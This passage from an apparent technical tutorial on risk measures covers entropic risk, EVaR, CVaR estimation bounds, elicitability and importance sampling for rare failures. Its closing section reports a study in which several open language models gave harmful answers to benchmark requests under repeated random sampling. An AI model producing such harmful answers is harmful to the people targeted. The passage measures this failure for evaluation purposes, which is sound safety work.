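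Since the last term is never negative, the adversary does best with $Q = Q^*$. A common method for training language models uses the same trade-off, with reward in place of loss.

At $\theta = 0.01$, the penalty is 100 minutes per unit of divergence. The adversary raises B's failure probability to 0.60, which gives an average loss of 300 minutes. Subtracting the penalty of about 209 minutes leaves the entropic risk of 90.6. At $\theta = 0.001$, the penalty per unit is ten times as large, so the adversary raises the failure probability only to 0.016, and the entropic risk is 6.5.

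The two adversaries reweight failures very differently when the failures vary in size. In the version of B where a stuck robot loses either 100 or 900 minutes, each with probability 0.005, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ raises both probabilities to 0.10. Entropic risk at $\theta = 0.01$ raises the probability of losing 900 minutes to about 0.976 and lowers the probability of losing 100 to about 0.0003. CVaR multiplies the probability of every failure in the tail by the same factor, but entropic risk can shift most of the probability to the largest loss.

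### Small theta and the problem of scale

For small $\theta$, entropic risk is close to a variance penalty. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big] = 1 + \theta\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\theta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] + \dots$$

Taking the logarithm, with $\log(1+u) = u - u^2/2 + \dots$, turns $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ into $\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mathbb{E}[X]^2$, which is the variance. Dividing by $\theta$ leaves

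$$\text{Ent}_\theta(X) = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\text{Var}(X) + \dots$$

B has an average of 5 and a variance of 2,475. At $\theta = 0.001$ the approximation gives 6.2, close to the exact 6.5. At $\theta = 0.01$ it gives 17.4, far below the exact 90.6, because the terms it omits contain higher powers of the loss.

Those terms also distinguish rare losses from rare gains. The approximation gives 17.4 for both B and the policy that has the same average and variance but whose rare outcome is a gain of 490. That policy's exact entropic risk at $\theta = 0.01$ is 9.0, about a tenth of B's.

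The expansion shows why entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. Doubling every loss doubles the average but quadruples the variance. At $\theta = 0.001$, doubling B's loss to 1,000 raises its entropic risk from 6.5 to 17.0, when positive homogeneity would require 12.9. In terms of the adversary, twice the loss means twice the gain from any change of probabilities at the same price, so the adversary buys more of it. *RASR* proves the exact rule, which for any $c > 0$ is

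$$\text{Ent}_\theta(cX) = c\,\text{Ent}_{c\theta}(X).$$

If a change of units doubles every loss, halving $\theta$ keeps the same preferences. Many planners accept having to adjust $\theta$ in this way because entropic risk is easy to calculate one step at a time.

### EVaR sets a fixed budget

*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) removes the dependence on scale by giving the adversary a budget instead of a price:

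$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] : \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\} = \inf_{\theta>0}\left\{\text{Ent}_\theta(X) + \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

If every loss doubles, the budget still buys the same probabilities, so EVaR exactly doubles. EVaR is coherent, whereas entropic risk is only convex.

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the budget is $\log 20$, about 3.0. With B, the adversary can use this budget to raise the failure probability to about 0.77, which gives an EVaR of about 384. The second form gives the same value at a $\theta$ of about 0.0116. The minimisation finds this $\theta$, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

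The budget of $\log(1/\alpha)$ comes from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities:

$$P(X \ge z) \le e^{-\theta z}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big].$$

Setting the right side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $z$ gives $\text{Ent}_\theta(X) + \log(1/\alpha)/\theta$, a level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. EVaR is the infimum of this expression over $\theta > 0$, so it is never below the VaR.

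EVaR is never below CVaR either. CVaR's adversary keeps the ratio $Q/P$ at or below $1/\alpha$, and KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is EVaR's limit. EVaR therefore allows every change that CVaR allows. In B, the divergence for CVaR's adversary is only 0.43, and the limit is 3.0. B's VaR, CVaR and EVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ are 0, 100 and 384.

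*RASR* recommends EVaR partly because its level has a meaning consistent with the levels of VaR and CVaR. Both CVaR and EVaR equal the plain average at $\alpha = 1$ and approach the worst case as $\alpha$ goes to zero, but in between, the same level can imply very different amounts of caution. For B, EVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ equals CVaR at about $\alpha = 0.013$. A is better than B under CVaR at levels below 0.5, and under EVaR at any level below about 0.996. A designer who switches from CVaR to EVaR and keeps $\alpha$ at 0.05 will get a much more cautious system.

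### Two wider families

A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the loss:

$$\rho_w(X) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\text{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

The weights $w(u)$ are non-negative, integrate to 1 and never increase with $u$, so a worse quantile never gets less weight than a better one. CVaR is the spectral risk measure with weight $1/\alpha$ up to $u = \alpha$ and zero beyond. VaR is not spectral, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

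Rockafellar shows how to build spectral measures by mixing CVaRs at different levels. These mixtures are useful when a single CVaR ignores too much of the distribution. At $\alpha = 0.005$, for example, CVaR is 500 both for B and for a policy that gets the robot stuck on every run. Giving half the weight to the average and half to this CVaR yields 252.5 for B and 500 for the other policy.

*Optimized certainty equivalents*, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle developed, generalise the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula in another direction:

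$$\text{OCE}_\varphi(X) = \min_\eta\big\{\eta + \mathbb{E}[\varphi(X-\eta)]\big\}.$$

The designer accepts $\eta$ as a certain loss and applies a penalty $\varphi(t)$ to the deviation $t$ from it. The penalty is convex, never decreases, and equals zero at zero, where its slope is 1 or, if it has a kink, its range of slopes includes 1. Choosing $\varphi(t) = t_+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and choosing $\varphi(t) = (e^{\theta t}-1)/\theta$ gives entropic risk. The designer can therefore use the same training program for either measure by changing only $\varphi$.

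The quadratic penalty $\varphi(t) = t + \theta t^2/2$ gives exactly the average plus $\theta/2$ times the variance. But this function decreases for $t$ below $-1/\theta$, which violates the conditions. This is why a variance penalty can count an unusually good outcome against a policy. EVaR belongs to neither family, but a program can compute it by minimising over both $\theta$ and $\eta$.

### What reweighting implies about a wrong model

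Suppose a designer trains a robot in a simulator whose probabilities differ from those in the real yard. If no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in the yard as in the simulator, the average real loss is at most the simulated CVaR. For B at $\alpha = 0.05$, the average delay is at most 100 minutes if the real failure rate is at most 20 percent. Risk aversion can therefore help even a designer who cares only about the average but doubts the simulator.

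Entropic risk gives a bound for every $Q$, however far it is from the simulator, by rearranging the formula for the adversary:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \text{Ent}_\theta(X) + \frac{1}{\theta}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, instead of ending at a cap, but it can be loose. If B's real failure rate is 5 percent, the average delay is 25, but the bound at $\theta = 0.01$ is about 95.

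These guarantees concern the average loss in the real yard. A designer who also wants a low CVaR there has to account for the tail and the model error together. If real probabilities are at most twice the simulated ones, the CVaR at 5 percent in the yard is at most the simulated CVaR at 2.5 percent. If B's failure rate in the yard is 2 percent, double its simulated rate, both CVaRs are 200.

Reweighting cannot introduce an outcome that the model left out. Akella and colleagues state formally that an outcome with probability zero under $P$ must also have probability zero under $Q$. If the yard has a canal and the simulator doesn't, no choice of $\alpha$ or $\theta$ will account for the robot falling in. Reweighting also cannot correct the size of a loss. If a stuck robot loses 5,000 minutes but the simulator records 500, the simulator will understate the CVaR by a factor of ten at any level.

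The cap of 20 at $\alpha = 0.05$ also comes from the designer's choice of tail share, not from evidence about the simulator's accuracy. Small errors can compound past this cap over a long episode. If each step of a disastrous run is 1.05 times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the whole run is more than 20 times as likely after 62 steps. Planners have separate *robust* models for such errors, in which an adversary changes the probabilities at each step. *RASR* cautions that applying CVaR or EVaR to the total return does not readily reduce to such a model.

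A risk measure on single runs also cannot distinguish a known failure rate from uncertainty about that rate. Suppose an operator is 90 percent sure that the yard is harmless but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it traps one robot in ten. The chance that any one run fails is again 0.01, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 100, just as when the operator knows that the failure rate is 1 percent.

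*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* studies the alternative of averaging over runs within each possible model, then applying the risk measure across models. When the operator knows the failure rate, the average delay is certain to be 5, so its CVaR is 5. When the operator is unsure, the average delay is 0 under one model and 50 under the other, and its CVaR is 50. A thousand robots in the harmful yard would all face the higher failure rate, and only the calculation across models reflects this.

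A designer who trusts some probabilities more than others can also choose directly which probabilities the adversary can change. Rockafellar describes a *distributed worst-case analysis*, which fixes the probabilities of broad groups of outcomes and takes the worst case within each group. Suppose the yard is wet on 20 percent of days, and the robot can get stuck only when it is wet. A designer who trusts the weather records but not the failure rates would give B a risk of $0.2 \times 500 + 0.8 \times 0 = 100$. This happens to equal B's CVaR at 5 percent, but it is based on what the designer knows about the yard.

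| Measure | Formula for a loss $X$ | Coherent? | Adversary | Meaning of the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}[X]$ | Yes | Cannot change anything | None |
| VaR | Smallest $z$ with $P(X>z)\le\alpha$ | No | None exists | $\alpha$: accepted chance of a larger loss |
| CVaR | $\min_\eta\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[(X-\eta)_+]/\alpha\}$ | Yes | Multiplies any probability by at most $1/\alpha$ | $\alpha$: share of worst outcomes in the average |
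| Entropic risk | $\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ | No, but convex | Pays $1/\theta$ per unit of KL divergence | $\theta$: aversion to risk, which depends on the units of loss |
| EVaR | $\inf_{\theta>0}\{\text{Ent}_\theta(X)+\frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\}$ | Yes | Has a KL budget of $\log(1/\alpha)$ | $\alpha$: tail level that sets the budget |
| Spectral | $\int_0^1 w(u)\,\text{VaR}_u(X)\,du$ | Yes | Mixes reweightings with different caps | $w$: weight on each quantile |
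| Optimized certainty equivalent | $\min_\eta\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X-\eta)]\}$ | For some $\varphi$; always convex | Pays a price that depends on $\varphi$ | $\varphi$: penalty for deviating from $\eta$ |

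## How accurately can tail risk be estimated from samples?

The formulas so far assume the loss distribution is known, but an engineer usually has only a list of losses from $n$ episodes. The simplest approach is to apply the formulas to this list, giving each recorded loss probability $1/n$. Statisticians call the result a *plug-in estimate*.

For CVaR the calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the losses from worst to best.
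2. Take as the estimated VaR, $\hat v$, the smallest recorded loss that at most $\alpha n$ of the others exceed.
3. Add up the excesses over $\hat v$, divide by $\alpha n$, and add $\hat v$ back:

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat v + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n (X_i - \hat v)_+.$$

Suppose ten runs lose 60, 41, 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0 minutes, and $\alpha = 0.2$. Two losses may lie above the threshold, so $\hat v = 12$. The excesses over $\hat v$ are 48 and 29, and the estimate is $12 + 77/2 = 50.5$, the average of the two largest losses.

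In *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) use a shorter formula that adds up every loss at or above the estimated VaR and divides by $\alpha n$. They assume continuous losses, for which the formula works, but it fails when many losses equal the VaR. For example, Policy A loses 10 minutes on every run, so every loss equals the VaR. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the shorter formula gives 200 minutes instead of 10.

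### The standard error

The Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is flat at its minimum, so a small error in $\hat v$ hardly changes the estimate. In large samples the estimate therefore varies about as much as an ordinary average of $(X-\text{VaR}_\alpha)_+/\alpha$ would. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big[(X-\text{VaR}_\alpha)_+\big]}{\alpha^2 n} = \frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)(\text{CVaR}_\alpha-\text{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n},$$

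where $s^2$ is the variance of the excess among outcomes in the tail. The $s^2$ term reflects differences in the size of tail losses. The other term reflects luck in how many samples land in the tail at all.

An exponential loss with mean 1 is a convenient test case because the excess over any threshold is also exponential with mean 1. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the VaR is $\log 20$, about 3.0, and the CVaR is about 4.0. The variance of the CVaR estimate is $(1 + 0.95)/(0.05n) = 39/n$, compared with $1/n$ for the plain average.

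| Tail level | Samples in the tail, of 1,000 | True value | Standard error | Data needed to match the average's absolute precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 1× |
| 0.10 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.14 | 19× |
| 0.05 | 50 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 39× |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.45 | 199× |

The factor of 39 applies when both estimates need the same error in minutes. For the same percentage error, estimating CVaR at 0.05 takes only about 2.4 times as much data as estimating the average, because the CVaR is four times as large as the average.

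The standard error is most useful when the estimate is close to normally distributed. Gao and Wang (2011), in *Asymptotic behavior of the empirical conditional value-at-risk*, proved a Berry–Esseen bound, which limits how far the estimate's distribution can be from normal at a given sample size. The normal approximation can be poor, as it is for Policy B. With 100 runs at $\alpha = 0.05$, Policy B's estimated CVaR is 100 minutes per failure in the batch, up to 500. The standard error is also about 100, but the estimate is exactly 0 in 37 percent of batches, since $0.99^{100} = 0.366$.

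### Why the estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimate uses the same data to find the threshold that minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression and to evaluate the expression at that threshold. Using the true VaR as the threshold would give the right answer on average, but the minimising threshold never gives a higher result on the same data. The plug-in estimate is therefore too low on average, or at best unbiased.

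The bias also follows from the concavity of CVaR in the probabilities, which Shapiro and Li (2026) prove in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. A mixture of two distributions has a CVaR at least as high as the same weighted average of their CVaRs. Recorded batches match the true distribution on average, so by Jensen's inequality the average of their CVaRs cannot exceed the true CVaR.

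For the exponential loss at $\alpha = 0.05$, the true value is 4.00, and the average estimate is 3.60 with 20 samples, 3.90 with 100 and 3.99 with 1,000. At 100 samples the bias is about 0.09 and the standard error is 0.62, so the bias matters little when evaluating one policy.

Choosing among policies makes the error much worse. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies on 1,000 episodes each, and all 20 have this same exponential loss. The lowest of the 20 CVaR estimates will be about 3.6 on average, which is about 10 percent below the true value, even though the chosen policy is no better than the others. A training program that compares thousands of candidates on one batch has far more chances to pick a policy whose estimate is low by luck. Testing the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes this selection bias from the reported figure, but it can't undo a bad choice.

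A small sample can lead to the wrong choice between A and B. There is a 37 percent chance that B has no failures in 100 runs. Its estimated CVaR is then 0, so it looks less risky than A, whose CVaR is 10. With 300 runs, the chance of this mistake falls to about 5 percent.

Prashanth and his co-authors study how to divide a fixed number of trials among several options to find the one with the lowest CVaR. After each round of trials, their algorithm drops the option with the highest estimated CVaR and uses later trials on the rest. For continuous losses with light tails, they prove that the chance of a wrong final choice falls exponentially with the number of trials, though slowly when two options have nearly equal CVaRs. The guarantee doesn't cover B, whose losses take only two values. Learning a policy over many steps needs even more data, because the policy also determines which states are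 sampled.

### Bounds for a finite sample

A standard error is an approximation, and it comes out as zero for a batch of B's runs without failures. A *concentration bound* gives a margin that holds with a stated probability at any sample size. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved two such bounds for losses that lie within a known range of width $R$. Each holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

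$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le \widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha + R\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha \ge \widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha - \frac{R}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The upper bound matters more for safety because it limits how far the true risk can exceed the estimate. For a continuous loss with a range of 500 minutes, and with 1,000 episodes, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 320 minutes above the estimate and 387 below.

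Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the upper margin by 1.4 and the lower one by 2. Wang and Gao (2010), in *Deviation inequalities for an estimator of the conditional value-at-risk*, tightened the lower margin so that it also scales as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. According to *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), their proof appears to need a continuous loss, though they don't say so. The 2023 paper gives a simpler proof for any bounded loss, including all-or-nothing failures like B's.

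Confusing the sign conventions for losses and rewards can produce incorrect error bounds. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) reports that an algorithm published by Tamkin and colleagues applied Brown's bounds for losses to rewards, for which the upper and lower bounds swap. The algorithm therefore used a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ where it needed $1/\alpha$, and its claimed performance was better than a proven limit allows.

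Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, took a different approach that also covers discrete losses. As *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains, it rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the recorded distribution and the true one. For $\delta \le 0.5$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the recorded share of losses at or below any level exceeds the true probability by no more than

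$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The upper bound is the CVaR of the worst distribution within that gap. Moving probability $\varepsilon$ from the smallest losses to the largest possible loss, $b$, produces this distribution. With 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0387. If B fails 10 times in those runs, the altered distribution has probability 0.0487 on a loss of 500, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 487. This is only slightly below 500, the maximum the operator knew before the first run.

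Thomas and Learned-Miller proved that their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's, and found that their upper bound was tighter in most of their experiments. B is a hard case for the upper bound because $\varepsilon$ is nearly as large as $\alpha$. The original paper stated that the upper bound did not depend on $b$, the largest possible loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this, since the upper bound does depend on $b$ but not on the smallest possible loss. In the example, each minute added to $b$ adds 0.77 minutes to the upper bound, so an engineer who doesn't know the largest possible loss can't use the bound.

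*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that depends mainly on the CVaR itself instead of the full range of losses, which helps when large losses are rare. For B with 1,000 runs, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 132 minutes above the estimate. However, that calculation uses the true CVaR of 100. An operator wouldn't know the true value and would first have to solve the inequality for it.

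An operator who knows how the system fails can get a tighter bound than any of these. If every failure causes a loss of exactly 500 and every other run causes none, the operator only needs to bound the failure rate. With ten failures in 1,000 runs, that rate is below about 1.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the CVaR is below about 170. All of these calculations assume independent runs. A thousand runs on the same wet afternoon provide much less information about the yard than a thousand spread over a year.

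### Heavy tails

Many losses have no known maximum. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a one-sided bound for unbounded losses with light tails, and Prashanth and his co-authors later proved a sharper, two-sided bound. A loss $X$ has a *light tail* if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ is finite for all $\lambda$ close enough to zero, as it is for the exponential loss. The two-sided bound shows how fast the error shrinks, but it contains a constant that depends on the unknown distribution, so an engineer could not use it to report a margin of error.

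With heavier tails the error can shrink more slowly. If $\mathbb{E}[|X|^p]$ is finite for some $p$ between 1 and 2, Prashanth and his co-authors obtain an error of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

When $p = 2$ (finite variance), this is the usual square-root rate, so halving the error takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much at $p = 1.5$ and 64 times as much at $p = 1.2$. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) finds the same rate for the error when the plug-in estimate is too low.

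To get this rate in both directions, Prashanth and his co-authors change the estimator. It ignores the $i$-th sample if its loss exceeds

$$B_i = \left(\frac{u\,i}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $u$ is a known upper limit on $\mathbb{E}[|X|^p]$. The cut-off rises as data accumulate, so a single enormous loss early on can't ruin the estimate. But enormous losses are what a safety engineer is looking for. For B, with $p = 2$, $u$ just above the true value of 2,500 and $\delta = 0.05$, the cut-off stays below 500 for about the first 300 runs. The estimator would discard every failure in those runs and report a CVaR of 0. B doesn't need this treatment, since its losses are bounded, but an engineer with 300 runs may not know that.

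At more extreme levels, too few samples fall in the tail, even when it is well behaved. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from less extreme losses. Importance sampling instead makes failures more common in the sample.

### Estimating entropic risk

The plug-in estimate of entropic risk replaces the expectation with a sample average:

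$$\widehat{\text{Ent}}_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\theta X_i}\right).$$

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the estimate is again too low on average. The possible estimates from 100 runs of B at $\theta = 0.01$ are as follows.

| Failures in 100 runs | Probability | Estimated entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
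| 1 | 37% | 90.6 |
| 2 | 18% | 137 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 169 or more |

The true entropic risk is 90.6, but the average estimate is about 73, because the first failure in a batch raises the estimate by 90.6 and the second raises it by only 47. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ has almost no bias on the same batches, because its estimate rises in proportion to the number of failures, up to five.

Expanding the logarithm to second order gives an approximate size for the bias:

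$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{Ent}}_\theta\big] - \text{Ent}_\theta(X) \approx -\frac{\theta}{2}\,\text{SE}^2,$$

where SE is the standard error of the estimate. Here SE is about 59, so the formula gives a bias of about $-17.6$, close to the actual $-17.8$. An engineer can estimate SE from the data and add the missing amount back. Another correction, the parametric bootstrap, fits a distribution to the data, simulates many batches from it, measures how far their estimates fall short of the fitted distribution's true entropic risk, and adds that shortfall.

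Neither correction works on the 37 percent of batches that contain no failures. Every loss in such a batch is 0, so the estimated standard error is 0, and nothing in the batch indicates that a fitted distribution should include a loss of 500. Bounding the risk requires outside knowledge. If the operator knows that a failure produces a loss of 500, then 100 runs without a failure give upper bounds, at 95 percent confidence, of 3 percent on the failure rate and about 168 on the entropic risk.

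Entropic risk also needs lighter tails than CVaR. If the loss is exponential with mean 1, entropic risk is infinite at every $\theta$ of 1 or more. When $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1, it is finite, but $e^{\theta X}$ has infinite variance, so the standard error above does not exist. The sample estimate is finite at any $\theta$, so an engineer cannot tell from it whether the true value is infinite.

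### Scoring forecasts against later outcomes

Each day, a bank forecasts its risk and then observes one loss. To compare two forecasting methods, it needs a score that is best on average when the forecast equals the true value. Squared error is such a score for the mean, because the mean is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. A risk measure is *elicitable* if such a score exists for it. The idea dates from work in the 1970s (He et al.), and Gneiting (2011) made it central to the evaluation of forecasts.

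VaR is elicitable, meaning that it minimizes the expected value of a score. For a forecast $v$ and a later loss $y$, the score is $(1-\alpha)(y-v)$ if the loss is above the forecast and $\alpha(v-y)$ if it is below. At $\alpha = 0.05$, underestimating the loss adds 19 times as much to the score as overestimating it by the same amount, and the 95 percent quantile minimizes the expected score.

Weber (2006) and Gneiting showed that CVaR is not elicitable. For example, at $\alpha = 0.05$, policy B and a policy C that always loses 100 both have a CVaR of 100. If there were a scoring rule under which the true CVaR always got the best expected score, 100 would be the best forecast for both policies. It would then also be the best forecast for a robot that flips a coin to choose between them, because the expected score for the coin flip is the average of the other two. But the worst 5 percent of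 the coin-flip outcomes consist of 0.5 percent with a loss of 500 and 4.5 percent with a loss of 100, so the robot's CVaR is 140 rather than 100.

Entropic risk passes this test because $e^{\theta\,\text{Ent}_\theta(X)}$ is the mean of $e^{\theta X}$. The squared error between $e^{\theta x}$ and $e^{\theta y}$ is therefore a valid score for a forecast $x$ when the observed loss is $y$, although the largest losses dominate this score.

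Fissler and Ziegel (2016) found a way around the problem for CVaR: score it together with VaR. The pair is *jointly elicitable* for losses with a finite average and a unique quantile at the chosen level. When CVaR is positive, a simple score of this kind for forecasts $v$ of VaR and $e$ of CVaR is

$$S(v,e,y) = \log e + \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{(y-v)_+}{\alpha}\right).$$

The bracket is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for a single loss. For any $e$, the bracket's expectation is lowest when $v$ is the VaR, and this minimum is the CVaR. Substituting it leaves $\log e + \text{CVaR}_\alpha/e$, which is lowest when $e$ is the CVaR.

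He and his co-authors doubt that scoring VaR and CVaR forecasts jointly can catch inaccurate CVaR forecasts. In their example, losses are normally distributed and $\alpha = 0.025$. A bank forecasts VaR exactly but sets CVaR too low, while a benchmark model forecasts CVaR exactly but sets VaR too low by the same percentage. The bank gets the better score for errors of up to 45 percent. They add that for a bank 15 times as large, the CVaR forecast has almost no effect on the score they use.

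Both problems depend on which score is chosen from Fissler and Ziegel's family. With the logarithmic score above, multiplying all losses and forecasts by 15 adds $\log 15$ to every score and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. In the same example, the penalty is then 0.22 for a 45 percent error in CVaR and 0.07 for the same error in VaR, so the benchmark scores better. Still, a joint score always trades one error against the other, so a regulator who cares only about CVaR can't be sure that the better-scoring model forecasts CVaR better.

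*Backtesting* checks whether one model's forecasts are acceptable. For VaR, this means counting the periods in which the loss exceeds the forecast VaR. If the forecasts are right, this happens with probability $\alpha$ in each period, independently of the past. Over 1,000 periods at $\alpha = 0.05$, the expected count is 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so 75 would be strong evidence against the model. The Basel rules use a count of this kind.

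He and his co-authors know of no equally direct test for CVaR. The existing tests check more than the CVaR figure. Acerbi and Székely (2014) simulate losses from the bank's own model to see whether the observed tail fits, and Costanzino and Curran (2015) check the exceedances at all levels beyond VaR together. Such a test can reject a model because part of its tail is wrong, even if its CVaR forecast is correct.

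A bank's CVaR forecasts are hard to check largely because each one has only one outcome. A robotics team that can run the same policy a thousand more times under the same conditions can recompute CVaR and compare the two estimates using their standard errors. A delivery company whose robots face different weather and traffic every day is closer to the bank's position.

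## What if the samples contain almost no failures?

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs is absent from about 90 percent of batches of 1,000 runs, since $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$. On those batches, the plug-in estimates of CVaR and entropic risk are the same as they would be for a system that never fails that way.

A batch without failures does put a ceiling on the failure rate $p$. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit:

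$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. After 1,000 clean runs the rate could still be 0.3 percent, thirty times the true rate in this example. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 if one failure turns up.

Measuring the failure rate takes far more data than bounding it. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ sampled runs, the relative standard error of the measured rate is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures, or a million runs if one run in 10,000 fails.

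Failures this rare still matter when a system is heavily used. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It gives one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63 percent of days.

### Importance sampling

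An engineer with a simulator can make failures more common and then correct for the change. Let $P$ be the true distribution of runs and $Q$ the altered one, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if run $x$ fails and 0 otherwise. The *importance sampling* estimate of the failure rate, from runs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from $Q$, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Each run has weight $P/Q$, so a failure that is 600 times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$ counts as one six-hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure that can happen under $P$ can also happen under $Q$.

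Suppose a delivery robot crosses four icy patches, slips on each with probability 0.1, and gets stuck only if it slips on all four. The failure rate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. The engineer knows how likely a slip is but not how often the robot gets stuck, and raises the slip probability in the simulator.

| Slip probability in the simulator | Expected failures in 1,000 runs | Weight of each failure | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
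|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unchanged) | 0.1 | 1 | 316% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 0.0016 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 410 | 0.00024 | 4% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0% |

In the last row every run fails and has a weight equal to the true failure rate, so a single run gives the exact answer. This is the ideal sampling distribution, which in general is

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,h(x)}{p}.$$

The ideal sampling distribution contains only failures, in their true proportions. Engineers can rarely sample from it, because they would have to know in advance which runs fail.

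The same idea works for losses of different sizes. For CVaR, the engineer applies the weights to the excesses $(X-\eta)_+$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and the ideal distribution is proportional to the original probability times the excess. For entropic risk, the ideal distribution is proportional to the original probability times $e^{\theta X}$, which is also the distribution that the adversary behind entropic risk chooses.

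A poor choice of $Q$ can be worse than no change at all. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)\right] - p^2\right),$$

which becomes very large if some failure is much rarer under $Q$ than under $P$. Suppose the robot can also tip over at a kerb, but only if it hasn't slipped at all and arrives at full speed, and that this too happens once in 10,000 runs. With the slip probability at 0.8, runs without a slip become rare, and a tipped robot appears about once in four million runs. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. The engineer will then report half the true failure rate with a small standard error. If a robot does tip over, that one run has a weight of 410 and adds 0.41 to an estimate that should be 0.0002. The variance is about 200 times that of ordinary sampling.

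Drawing a tenth of the runs from the unchanged simulator keeps every weight at or below 10, so the variance is at most about ten times that of ordinary sampling. But to improve on ordinary sampling, the engineer still needs some idea of how failures arise. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) point out in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* that nobody may know which way to shift the probabilities for a large portfolio of complicated options.

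### Rare harmful answers from language models

Angell and colleagues first measured how much ordinary safety tests miss. They took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details, and used them without a *jailbreak*, which is wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Five open models answered each request once with *greedy* decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. A separate judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

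| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

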